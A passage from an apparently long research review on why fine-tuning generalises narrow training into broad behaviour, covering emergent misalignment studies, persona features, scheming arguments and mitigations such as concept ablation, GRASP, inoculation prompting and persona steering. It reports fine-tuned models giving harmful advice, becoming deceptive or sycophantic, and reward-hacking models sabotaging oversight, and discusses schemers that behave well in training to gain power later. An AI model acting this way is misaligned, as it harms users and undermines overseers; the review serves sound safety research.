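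The middle layers therefore seem to account for much of the change, though other layers can contribute too. The effect also depends on the training recipe. Meta's assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B was considerably less sensitive to hints than Tulu-3-8B, although both start from the same pretrained model.

Rewarding correct answers made models more sensitive to misleading hints, perhaps because few of the RL prompts contained such hints, so training provided almost no evidence against following them. *Correlation or Causation* reported instead that RL reduced reliance on spurious features. A difference in how often the shortcut led to wrong answers in training could explain both results.

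The hint is a feature of the prompt, and adopting the user's answer is a strategy, so this study involves both kinds of ease and doesn't separate them. The heads that existed before RL suggest that the hint was already easy to detect. But the extractability hypothesis is about how easily a model can extract one feature compared with another, and Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how easily the models could work out the correct answer.

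Another of their results hints that this comparison matters. When Tulu-3-8B reasoned before answering, the share of arithmetic questions on which it switched answers fell from 84% to 10%. On knowledge questions, where reasoning helps less because the model cannot calculate the answer, the share fell only from 92% to 64%. Perhaps the model relied less on the hint when the correct answer became easier to find. However, this result concerns how the model behaves on a single question, not which rule it learns in training.

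### How much RL adds to the model

If RL mostly changes how a model uses features from pretraining, it should introduce few new ones. The crosscoder study, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tests this more fairly than Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of published models, because its supervised and RL versions started from the same model and used the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, which then changed little. RL made smaller changes that continued throughout training.

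The supervised version also lost more of its earlier abilities. On a test of common-sense questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before fine-tuning, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning, although both methods had improved its maths.

The researchers then looked at questions that the original model got wrong and the RL version got right. They found a small set of features that were more active in the RL version on every task. Switching these features off made the RL version worse, and strengthening them in the original model made it better, even on tasks they had not used to find the features. RL therefore improved the model at least partly by strengthening its use of features that the original model could already respond to.

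A "feature" here is a pattern of activity inside the network, and it may not correspond to a property of the prompt, such as the presence of a hint. The crosscoder also doesn't measure how many examples a model would need to learn to use each feature. RL's modest changes fit the extractability hypothesis, but a policy that only repeated its most common successful strategies would also need few new features.

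## Can the bias explain broad behavioural change after narrow training?

RL on maths problems leaves most of a model's features unchanged, but fine-tuning on an equally narrow task can change a model's behaviour on almost any topic. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

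The model gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

The training data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general". Good answers to unrelated questions would contradict the general rule, but the data contain none. This resembles the film-review task with no s-only prompts, where GPT-2 could earn full reward by following either the score or the word "review".

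The extractability hypothesis does not obviously predict that a model will learn the general rule, to misbehave on every prompt, over the narrow rule, to misbehave only on programming requests. The narrow rule requires GPT-4o to detect whether the prompt is a programming request, which must be one of the easiest features for it to extract, while the general rule doesn't depend on any feature of the prompt. To explain emergent misalignment, the hypothesis would also have to cover behaviour, predicting that fine-tuning favours whichever change in behaviour is easiest for the model to make.

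### Bad advice in other domains

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

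The researchers also used RL to train o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model still became misaligned in many of the domains, even though it received only a score. Supervised fine-tuning instead uses thousands of complete answers, which might pass on a malicious style from the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

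Under RL, a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made little difference in the supervised experiments. This is expected if the outcome depends on a strategy's prior probability, since RL can reinforce harmful answers only if the model sometimes writes them. Emergent misalignment under RL may therefore depend on both how often the model gives harmful answers before training and how easily it can represent harmful behaviour.

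### Why the general rule might be cheaper

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compare the two rules directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They note that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, which suggests that researchers have poor intuitions about what models learn from ambiguous data.

They found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but only with extra pressure. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the loss takes the form

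$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets better at imitating the bad medical advice. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is a KL penalty that measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's on questions outside medicine. The penalty acts as evidence against the general rule, much as s-only prompts count against the word "review". Without it, the model learns the general rule from the same medical data.

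The researchers compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model's parameters, measured by the norm of the change. Stability is how little the loss rises when the solution is perturbed. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which fits Anguita and colleagues' theory that fine-tuning favours directions the network used in pretraining.

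Only the narrow solution needed a KL penalty, which may restrain the model in ways that have nothing to do with harmful advice, so some of that solution's disadvantage could come from the penalty itself. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives some reason to take this objection seriously. It studies subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even though those outputs don't mention them. A strong KL penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but also reduced accuracy on the training task from 99.9% to 87.6%. Another form of regularisation reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. How much performance is lost by keeping a model's behaviour narrow therefore seems to depend partly on the method.

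### Cost in weights and cost in bits

Efficiency and MDL both measure how much learning requires, the first in changes to the weights and the second in labelled data. Soligo and colleagues did not measure description lengths, and Lovering and colleagues did not measure the size of the weight changes, so the relationship between the two measures is theoretical.

In the two-feature model from the discussion of mechanisms, the two measures agree. A feature with strength $a$ and weight $w$ contributes $aw$ to the output. If the correct output is 1 and the weight can grow only to $N$, the loss is

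$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - aN)^2$$

as long as $aN$ is below 1. With $N = 0.2$, a feature of strength 3 gets the loss down to 0.08, and a feature of strength 1 only to 0.32. The stronger feature is more efficient, and it also has the shorter description length, since MDL is very roughly proportional to $1/a^2$.

High extractability could explain why the general solution is efficient, but not why it is stable. To produce an output of 1, the stronger feature needs a weight of 0.33 and the weaker one a weight of 1. Adding 0.1 to each weight changes the outputs by 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so the stronger feature is less stable. If each weight instead changes by 10%, the features are equally stable. One possible reason the narrow solution is less stable is that it has to combine harmful advice with a check on the topic, and a perturbation that disrupts either one would spoil it.

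If efficiency explains emergent misalignment, then penalising large weights should push a model further towards the general rule. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, report results that bear on this. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe medical or sports advice, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers in the training domain and in others such as cooking and DIY. The two rates followed the relationship

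$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The slope $\beta$ shows how quickly unsafe behaviour spreads as the model learns the training task. Suppose that unsafe answers rise from 50% to 84% in the training domain, and that the rate in another domain was 20% beforehand. With a slope of 0.63, the rate in the other domain rises to about 42%, and with a slope of 0.37 it rises to about 32%.

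For each pair of domains, the models mostly fell along the same line, although OLMo-3-7B had a much shallower slope than the others on one pair. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, hardly changed the slope. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes under different amounts of weight decay differed by at most 0.13. Stronger weight decay mainly made the model learn less in both domains. These results count somewhat against the efficiency explanation, though the weight decay settings may have been too mild to matter in a fairly short training run.

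The choice of which layers to train mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers near the input, unsafe advice spread from medicine to DIY with a slope of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for three layers near the output. Excessive flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained, so the pattern for unsafe advice may not hold for every behaviour.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions without using a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, hoping that some would produce less broad misalignment. On their largest set of questions about harmful topics, no run beat a run with a higher training loss by more than about 2 points out of 100 on harmlessness. The gap reached 17 points on a set of only 24 questions, which they attribute to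 the small sample. So ordinary variation in training does not seem to lead to the narrow rule, at least for this model and dataset.

### Which questions the change reaches

Fine-tuning changes the answers to some questions far more than others, so "behave badly in general" is too simple a description of what these models learn. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's activations before fine-tuning could predict these differences. They reduced the activations for each prompt to 150 numbers and fitted a linear model to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The linear model explained 22% to 52% of the variation on held-out questions, depending on the dataset and how they summarised the activations. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from its assistant version.

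Some of this predictive power may have little to do with how fine-tuning generalises. A question about making money quickly is easier to answer harmfully than a request to correct a spelling mistake, and the activations surely reflect that difference.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) did more to rule this out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They kept only prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each one was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

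The figure overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, though they found a similar pattern across many layers. For comparison, they also instructed the original models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them. Across four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the instruction. But the correlation with the instruction varied widely between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, it was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

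The results suggest that models learn something between the two rules, closer to "behave badly on prompts like these". Kernel theory would predict this, because a training step on one prompt has a larger effect on prompts that the network represents similarly.

The connection to extractability is looser, because distance measures how similarly the model represents two prompts, while MDL measures how many examples it needs to learn to tell them apart. If a model represents questions about medicine and DIY in nearly the same way, it should need more examples to learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Researchers could test this by measuring the description length for distinguishing the training domain from each of the others, then checking whether bad behaviour spreads most to the domains that take the most bits to distinguish.

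### Does the model already have a harmful persona?

The general rule would be easy to learn if pretraining had already given the model a representation of a harmful character, or persona, that fine-tuning could strengthen. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into many patterns. They identified ten patterns, out of 2.1 million, that strongly control misalignment in GPT-4o. The most effective seems to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

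In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to texts in a sample of one million web documents. The retrieved texts often contained stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Such stories could plausibly have created the features, but the clearest test would be to pretrain a model without those stories.

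*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a candidate feature in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, with an instruction that described the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar in four unrelated domains, including code.

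Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. This is strong evidence that the model can use them to produce broad misalignment. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show why training favours the general rule when the model could learn either one.

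Nadaf also measured the curvature of the loss along a separate set of directions in the model's weights, derived from the changes that harmful fine-tuning had made in three published models. The total curvature was about seven times that along random directions, so a small change to the weights along the derived directions had a larger effect. This fits the idea that the general solution is efficient. It fits less well with the idea that the solution is stable, though Soligo and colleagues perturbed models after fine-tuning, while Nadaf measured curvature in the original model.

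The persona explanation comes in two versions. One is that the model treats the training data as evidence about what sort of author would write them, and then behaves like that author everywhere. This would explain why describing the insecure code as course material made such a difference. The other is that the directions useful for the narrow task also happen to control behaviour elsewhere, so broad misalignment is a side effect. Nadaf's results do not clearly favour either:

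- **The first training step.** Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational purpose. But a step on harmless conversations pushed it further in that direction than either.
- **Behaviour after training.** The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. This is the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found with GPT-4o.
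- **Spreading the bad examples out.** The same number of bad examples caused more broad misalignment when they came from four domains than from one. The evidence hypothesis predicts this, since examples in several domains count against any rule limited to one of them.

Li and colleagues argue against a single harmful persona. They calculated the direction in which each fine-tuning dataset moved a model's activations. In Olmo-3.1-32B, bad medical advice and risky financial advice moved the activations in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), but bad medical advice and insecure code did not (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

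These results may be compatible with Nadaf's. He measured what a model represents before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues measured what each dataset changed. A model could have one shared distinction between reckless and cautious speakers, and different datasets could still change the model in different ways. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B, and Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, so a direct comparison would require both measurements in the same model.

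A model's training history also affects how broadly it generalises. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on one task without a system prompt (the opening instructions that set a model's role), then on another task with a particular system prompt. The first stage made what the model learned in the second stage spread further beyond that system prompt. It also brought the model's representation of its persona under that prompt closer to its default persona. This resembles the intermediate-training experiment proposed earlier for BERT, because the later data stay the same while the starting model changes. The result suggests that what a model already represents can affect how it generalises, although the researchers measured distances between personas, not description lengths.

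### When length and format matter

Surface features of the training answers can also affect how far misalignment spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. If the models had learned only a rule about harmful content, the rate would not have changed, so they must also have learned something tied to the format.

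Length seems to matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on the risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance was largely an artefact of the data.

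Here too, the model could have learned an easy surface feature. In the unmatched data, safe answers were long and risky ones were short, so the model could fit much of the difference by changing the length of its answers. Length is often easy to extract, as the BERT measurements showed.

There are at least two other explanations. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so the safe phase may have trained the model more. The judge, another language model that scored the answers, may also have given answers higher scores for being longer. Rao and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and they used only one model and mainly one dataset. A better test would add long risky answers and short safe ones, the equivalents of s-only and t-only examples. If the model had learned to associate length with safety, it should do badly on questions that call for a short answer. The experiment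 shows that length can confound a study of alignment, but not that the model relied on length as a feature.

### What counts as broad misalignment

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. Most studies use a small set of open-ended questions and report the share of misaligned answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, instead measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and left out test questions from the training domain. If $r$ is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ is how often it did so afterwards, their score is

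$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore scores 0.4, because the model has moved 40% of the way to the worst possible rate.

The average score over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored so low because the fine-tuning method left part of its unusual architecture unchanged. Ministral lost some general ability, which could account for part of its high score.

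Scores on the usual eight questions tracked the overall change reasonably well (rank correlation 0.84), but often did not show which behaviours had changed. On average over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on incorrect maths also produced no misaligned answers, but raised deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what would be expected by chance.

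This makes emergent misalignment harder to explain as a choice between two rules. If there were a single, easily learned general rule, different datasets should raise the eight behaviours in roughly fixed proportions. The proportions varied considerably, so "behave badly in general" probably covers several dispositions, some of which may be easier to learn than others. But the study used only one training run per model and dataset, so some of the variation may come from chance differences between runs.

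### From cheap concepts to goals

A model can have a broad disposition, such as giving bad advice on many topics, without having a goal. Some writers on AI risk argue that training will tend to produce models with goals that are simple to represent. Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023) as it applies to schemers, which are models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, so training could settle on the simplest of them, whereas the goal that the developers intend is specific and perhaps complicated. A simpler goal would leave more of the network free for earning reward.

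Carlsmith expects the saving in bits to be small. A model capable of scheming must already understand what its developers want and how they reward it, so it already has those concepts and needs extra bits only to specify one of them. Choosing among a million equally accessible concepts takes about 20 bits, and making one of them 16 times as accessible saves only four. For an ideal Bayesian learner, four or five clear counterexamples could outweigh that advantage. Fine-tuning is much less efficient. GPT-2 needed hundreds of counterexamples to stop using the word "A" as a cue, so a small difference in accessibility could matter more in practice than this calculation suggests.

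In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), a reply to Carlsmith and others, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny that a network has a separate slot for a goal that the rest of the network serves. They see goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which goal is easiest to put in the slot, although training could still favour some patterns of behaviour over others.

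The argument from extractability to goals needs several steps, and the evidence gets thinner at each one:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can easily extract the concept | Good for some concepts. Probes and persona directions show that models represent them, but few studies measure the cost |
| Fine-tuning favours easily extracted features when the data fit several rules | Moderate. The correlations in BERT and GPT-2 support it, but causation is unproven |
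| The same bias applies to broad dispositions | Some. The general solution is more efficient and stable than the narrow one, but no one has compared their description lengths |
| The disposition carries over to new situations | Good for related prompts, weaker for distant ones |
| The model pursues the concept as a goal, choosing actions for their consequences | Almost none from these studies, which mostly score answers to single questions |
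| Training selects the goal that is cheapest to represent | None |

A bad answer about medicine and a bad answer about money could come from one goal, such as harming the user, or from a habit of writing careless advice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need tasks in which they predict different actions. For example, a model with the goal of harming the user should give accurate advice when that would do more damage.

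Even if the last two steps hold, concepts that are easy to extract need not be bad ones. Intended concepts such as honesty and helpfulness may also be easy to extract, because people write about them constantly. David Wheaton makes a related argument in *Deceptive Alignment Is <1% Likely by Default* (2023). He expects a model to understand the goal its developers intend before it develops long-term goals of its own, so training can lead it directly to adopt the intended goal. The supervised experiments give this some support, since BERT relied on a grammatical rule rather than a planted cue when the rule was easier to extract.

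A worrying possibility is that proxies for reward are also easy to extract. A capable model can probably predict "the user will agree with this" or "this will pass the tests" easily. The training evidence may also favour these proxies, because the target feature is by definition whatever determines the reward. If a grader makes mistakes, the target is "the grader will approve" rather than "the answer is right". Every confident error that the grader rewards is then evidence against the intended concept, and more training data from the same grader would make the proxy's advantage clearer.

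Wang and colleagues report that models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned. These changes look more like behaviours useful for getting past a grader than a general wish to do harm. The result doesn't show whether the models had adopted reward as a goal, or whether a proxy was easier for them to extract than the intended concept.

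## Can developers change which feature fine-tuning picks?

Cruz and colleagues end their GPT-2 study with three suggestions for developers: choose pretraining data that encourage the wanted features, erase a pretrained model's representation of unwanted ones, and add fine-tuning examples in which the unwanted feature occurs alone. They tested only the last. Other researchers have since tried versions of the second and added a fourth approach, inducing the unwanted behaviour by other means during training so that there is less pressure on the model to learn it. Most of this newer work aims to prevent emergent misalignment, and measures the model's behaviour rather than how many bits it takes to extract a feature.

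### Adding counterexamples

The most direct method is to raise the s-only rate. For the film reviews, that means adding low-scoring prompts that contain the word "review".

The number of s-only examples the model needs depends on the target feature, because these examples count against the spurious feature without teaching the model what to use instead. In the two-feature model, when the spurious feature is much stronger than the target, the s-only rate needed in a fixed training time is roughly proportional to $1/a_t^2$, where $a_t$ is the target's strength. Halving that strength roughly quadruples the number of s-only examples needed. This agrees with the GPT-2 thresholds, at least in direction.

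Adding too many prompts that contain only the spurious feature (s-only) can backfire. In the whitespace task, GPT-2 probably learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Adding prompts that contain only the target feature (t-only) as well would avoid this. With equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt (both features, neither, s-only and t-only), half call for positive text, and the spurious feature doesn't help predict which half. But t-only prompts can be hard to write.

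A developer also has to suspect that the model relies on the word "review" before writing prompts that isolate it. New examples introduce their own regularities, such as the sentence templates that BERT may have memorised from HANS-like data, or the longer answers that distorted Rao and colleagues' experiment.

Added data can also leave a narrower version of the unwanted rule in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were fish dishes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers replaced "road trip" with "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes contradict the rule "behave badly in general" but not the rule "behave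 badly when fish or the sea comes up".

Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced the same pattern. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code did not remove the effect either.

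The helpful conversations did not look like code, so the experiment did not test well-chosen counterexamples. Good answers in code-like formats might have worked much better, but a developer would have to think of that format first.

### Blocking the unwanted feature

Instead of adding evidence against a feature, a developer can make it unavailable while the model trains. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. It has four steps:

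1. Find candidate directions in the residual stream. One version uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and another uses a sparse autoencoder.
2. Use labels to pick out the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune the model on the task while removing those directions. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, this replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (v\cdot h)\,v$. The same projection applies to the gradients.
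4. Stop removing the directions once training is over.

In the two-feature model, ablation sets $a_s$ to zero during training. The weight on the spurious feature then gets no gradient and stays at zero, so the model has to learn to produce its whole output from the target feature, even if the training data contain no counterexamples. The spurious feature returns after training, but the model hasn't learned to use it.

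The cost is that the pretrained model may need the same direction for the task. On insecure code, CAFT reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0.5% with PCA and to 2.4% with the autoencoder, according to figures that Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) give in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. The score on the trained task, which is the share of completions with a vulnerability, fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%. (The task here is itself undesirable, but it serves to test whether a method can keep what the model was meant to learn and block the rest.)

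### Finding the unwanted direction without labels

CAFT needs someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP that finds it from the fine-tuned weights. It rests on three assumptions about the gradient from each training example:

- The unwanted factor, such as a malicious persona, pushes the weights in the same pattern in every example, and only the size of the push varies.
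- The task is complex, so its average push is spread over many patterns. Insecure code, for instance, includes several kinds of vulnerability.
- The unwanted factor's push is much larger than the task's, because the pretrained model did not expect the two to go together.

If all three hold, the largest single component of the weight change should be the unwanted factor. The identification theorem sets a minimum for how closely the two match. Let $A$ measure the match, with 1 meaning that the method finds the factor exactly. Then

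$$A \ge 1 - \frac{2m}{b\sqrt{r}} - \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the average size of the unwanted push, $m$ the size of the task's average push and $r$ the number of patterns it is spread over. The error $\varepsilon$ comes from variation between examples. It shrinks with more data, but the middle term does not. If the unwanted push is five times the size of the task's and the task uses 16 patterns, the middle term is 0.1. If the two pushes are equal, it is 0.5 and the guarantee is weak.

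GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and records the main direction of the change at each place where training altered the weights. It then discards that model and retrains from the pretrained one, removing the recorded directions from every gradient. Unlike CAFT, it preserves the pretrained model's existing use of these directions and blocks only new reliance on them.

The researchers tested it on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They asked eight questions 100 times each and counted misaligned answers with and without the incoherent ones:

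| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, about 2 passes through the data | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
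| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all of the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task score, but the 98% compares GRASP after three passes over the training data with a baseline after about two. After two passes, GRASP kept 92% and scored slightly lower on the task than CAFT with the autoencoder. Its advantage over CAFT in task performance may therefore come partly from longer training.

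The rows with a labelled direction show another way that blocking can fail, as misalignment came back in the second pass. The researchers attribute this to the model finding new directions for the same persona. GRASP did not have this problem here.

GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, without changing how closely the model followed the style of the medical data. A third test used financial posts from Reddit, most of them with a right-leaning slant. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the estimated probability of a right-leaning response on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The model trained with GRASP also scored higher for the substance of its financial advice than the one trained without it (0.99 against 0.77 out of 5), but the model had scored 1.69 before any fine-tuning,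 so there was little improvement for GRASP to preserve.

The researchers chose tasks that plausibly fit their assumptions. The GPT-2 tasks probably don't fit them, because a target such as "the score is high" is about as simple as the word "review". The largest component could then belong to the target, and removing it would make the problem worse. The researchers suggest that developers inspect the component and decide whether to remove it, so the method still requires some knowledge of what is unwanted.

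### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, leaves the training answers unchanged, and removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method at the same time, in separate papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

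Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. This fits how the log loss works, because the push to raise a word's score equals one minus the word's probability. If the model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it, the push drops from 0.99 to 0.1. The effect is much like gradient starvation, except that the developer deliberately reduces the gradient for the unwanted behaviour.

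A two-stage experiment supports the explanation. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then used "You are Bob" as the inoculation prompt. This prompt worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. The equivalent prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice", had a weaker effect, and the researchers could not explain why.

Wichers and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a contest between a target and a spurious feature. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others 0 to 2. The test data reversed this pattern. With the best wording, telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the training data had no counterexamples. Prompts that named a different feature,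 such as food, did much worse.

The two-feature model suggests a limit to inoculation. Suppose the spurious feature is three times as strong as the target, the two always occur together, and the prompt supplies half of the correct output. The features then split the other half in the same 90:10 ratio as before, so the spurious feature contributes 0.45 and the target 0.05. If the prompt supplies the whole output, the model learns neither. Inoculation therefore weakens the shortcut but gives the target no advantage. It should work best when the unwanted feature explains only part of the answer, as in the restaurant data, where the model still has to read the review to tell a 3 from a 4. Ablation does not have this limit, because it forces the model to rely entirely on the target.

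Inoculation also failed or partly failed in several experiments:

- One prompt against excessive agreement told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing the word "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model *more* likely to misbehave when asked to.
- Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its habit of writing in capitals.

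Both papers used supervised fine-tuning. For RL, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training at Anthropic. But they also warn that the prompt can shift exploration towards the unwanted strategy. A policy prompted to cheat while it samples answers will cheat more often, which gives RL more cheating to reinforce.

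### Steering towards the trait

Preventative steering has the same effect, but works by changing the model's activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). During fine-tuning, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream, so the model already tends to show the trait and its weights don't need to change to produce it. The developer stops adding the vector before using the model. CAFT removes the direction during training, whereas steering adds more of it, but both reduce how much learning the trait can lower the training loss.

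Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three models trained to show sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, the trained models showed the trait 89% to 100% of the time. The table gives the rates with the strongest steering, and the share of harmful requests from a test called HarmBench that succeeded without and with it:

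| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Successful attacks after hallucination training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering only partly suppressed the traits. Steering against hallucination changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination itself. The change was mostly an improvement, but sycophancy steering raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama from 8.2% to 11.9%, and the safety tests often gave conflicting results. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these runs, so they would not have revealed the side effects. Each result comes from a single run.

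Riché and colleagues compared the methods on nine tasks. Each training set paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice, so a method could not succeed just by preventing the model from learning. Among existing methods, inoculation prompting and preventative steering offered the best trade-offs on average. CAFT did worse, and a KL penalty did worst.

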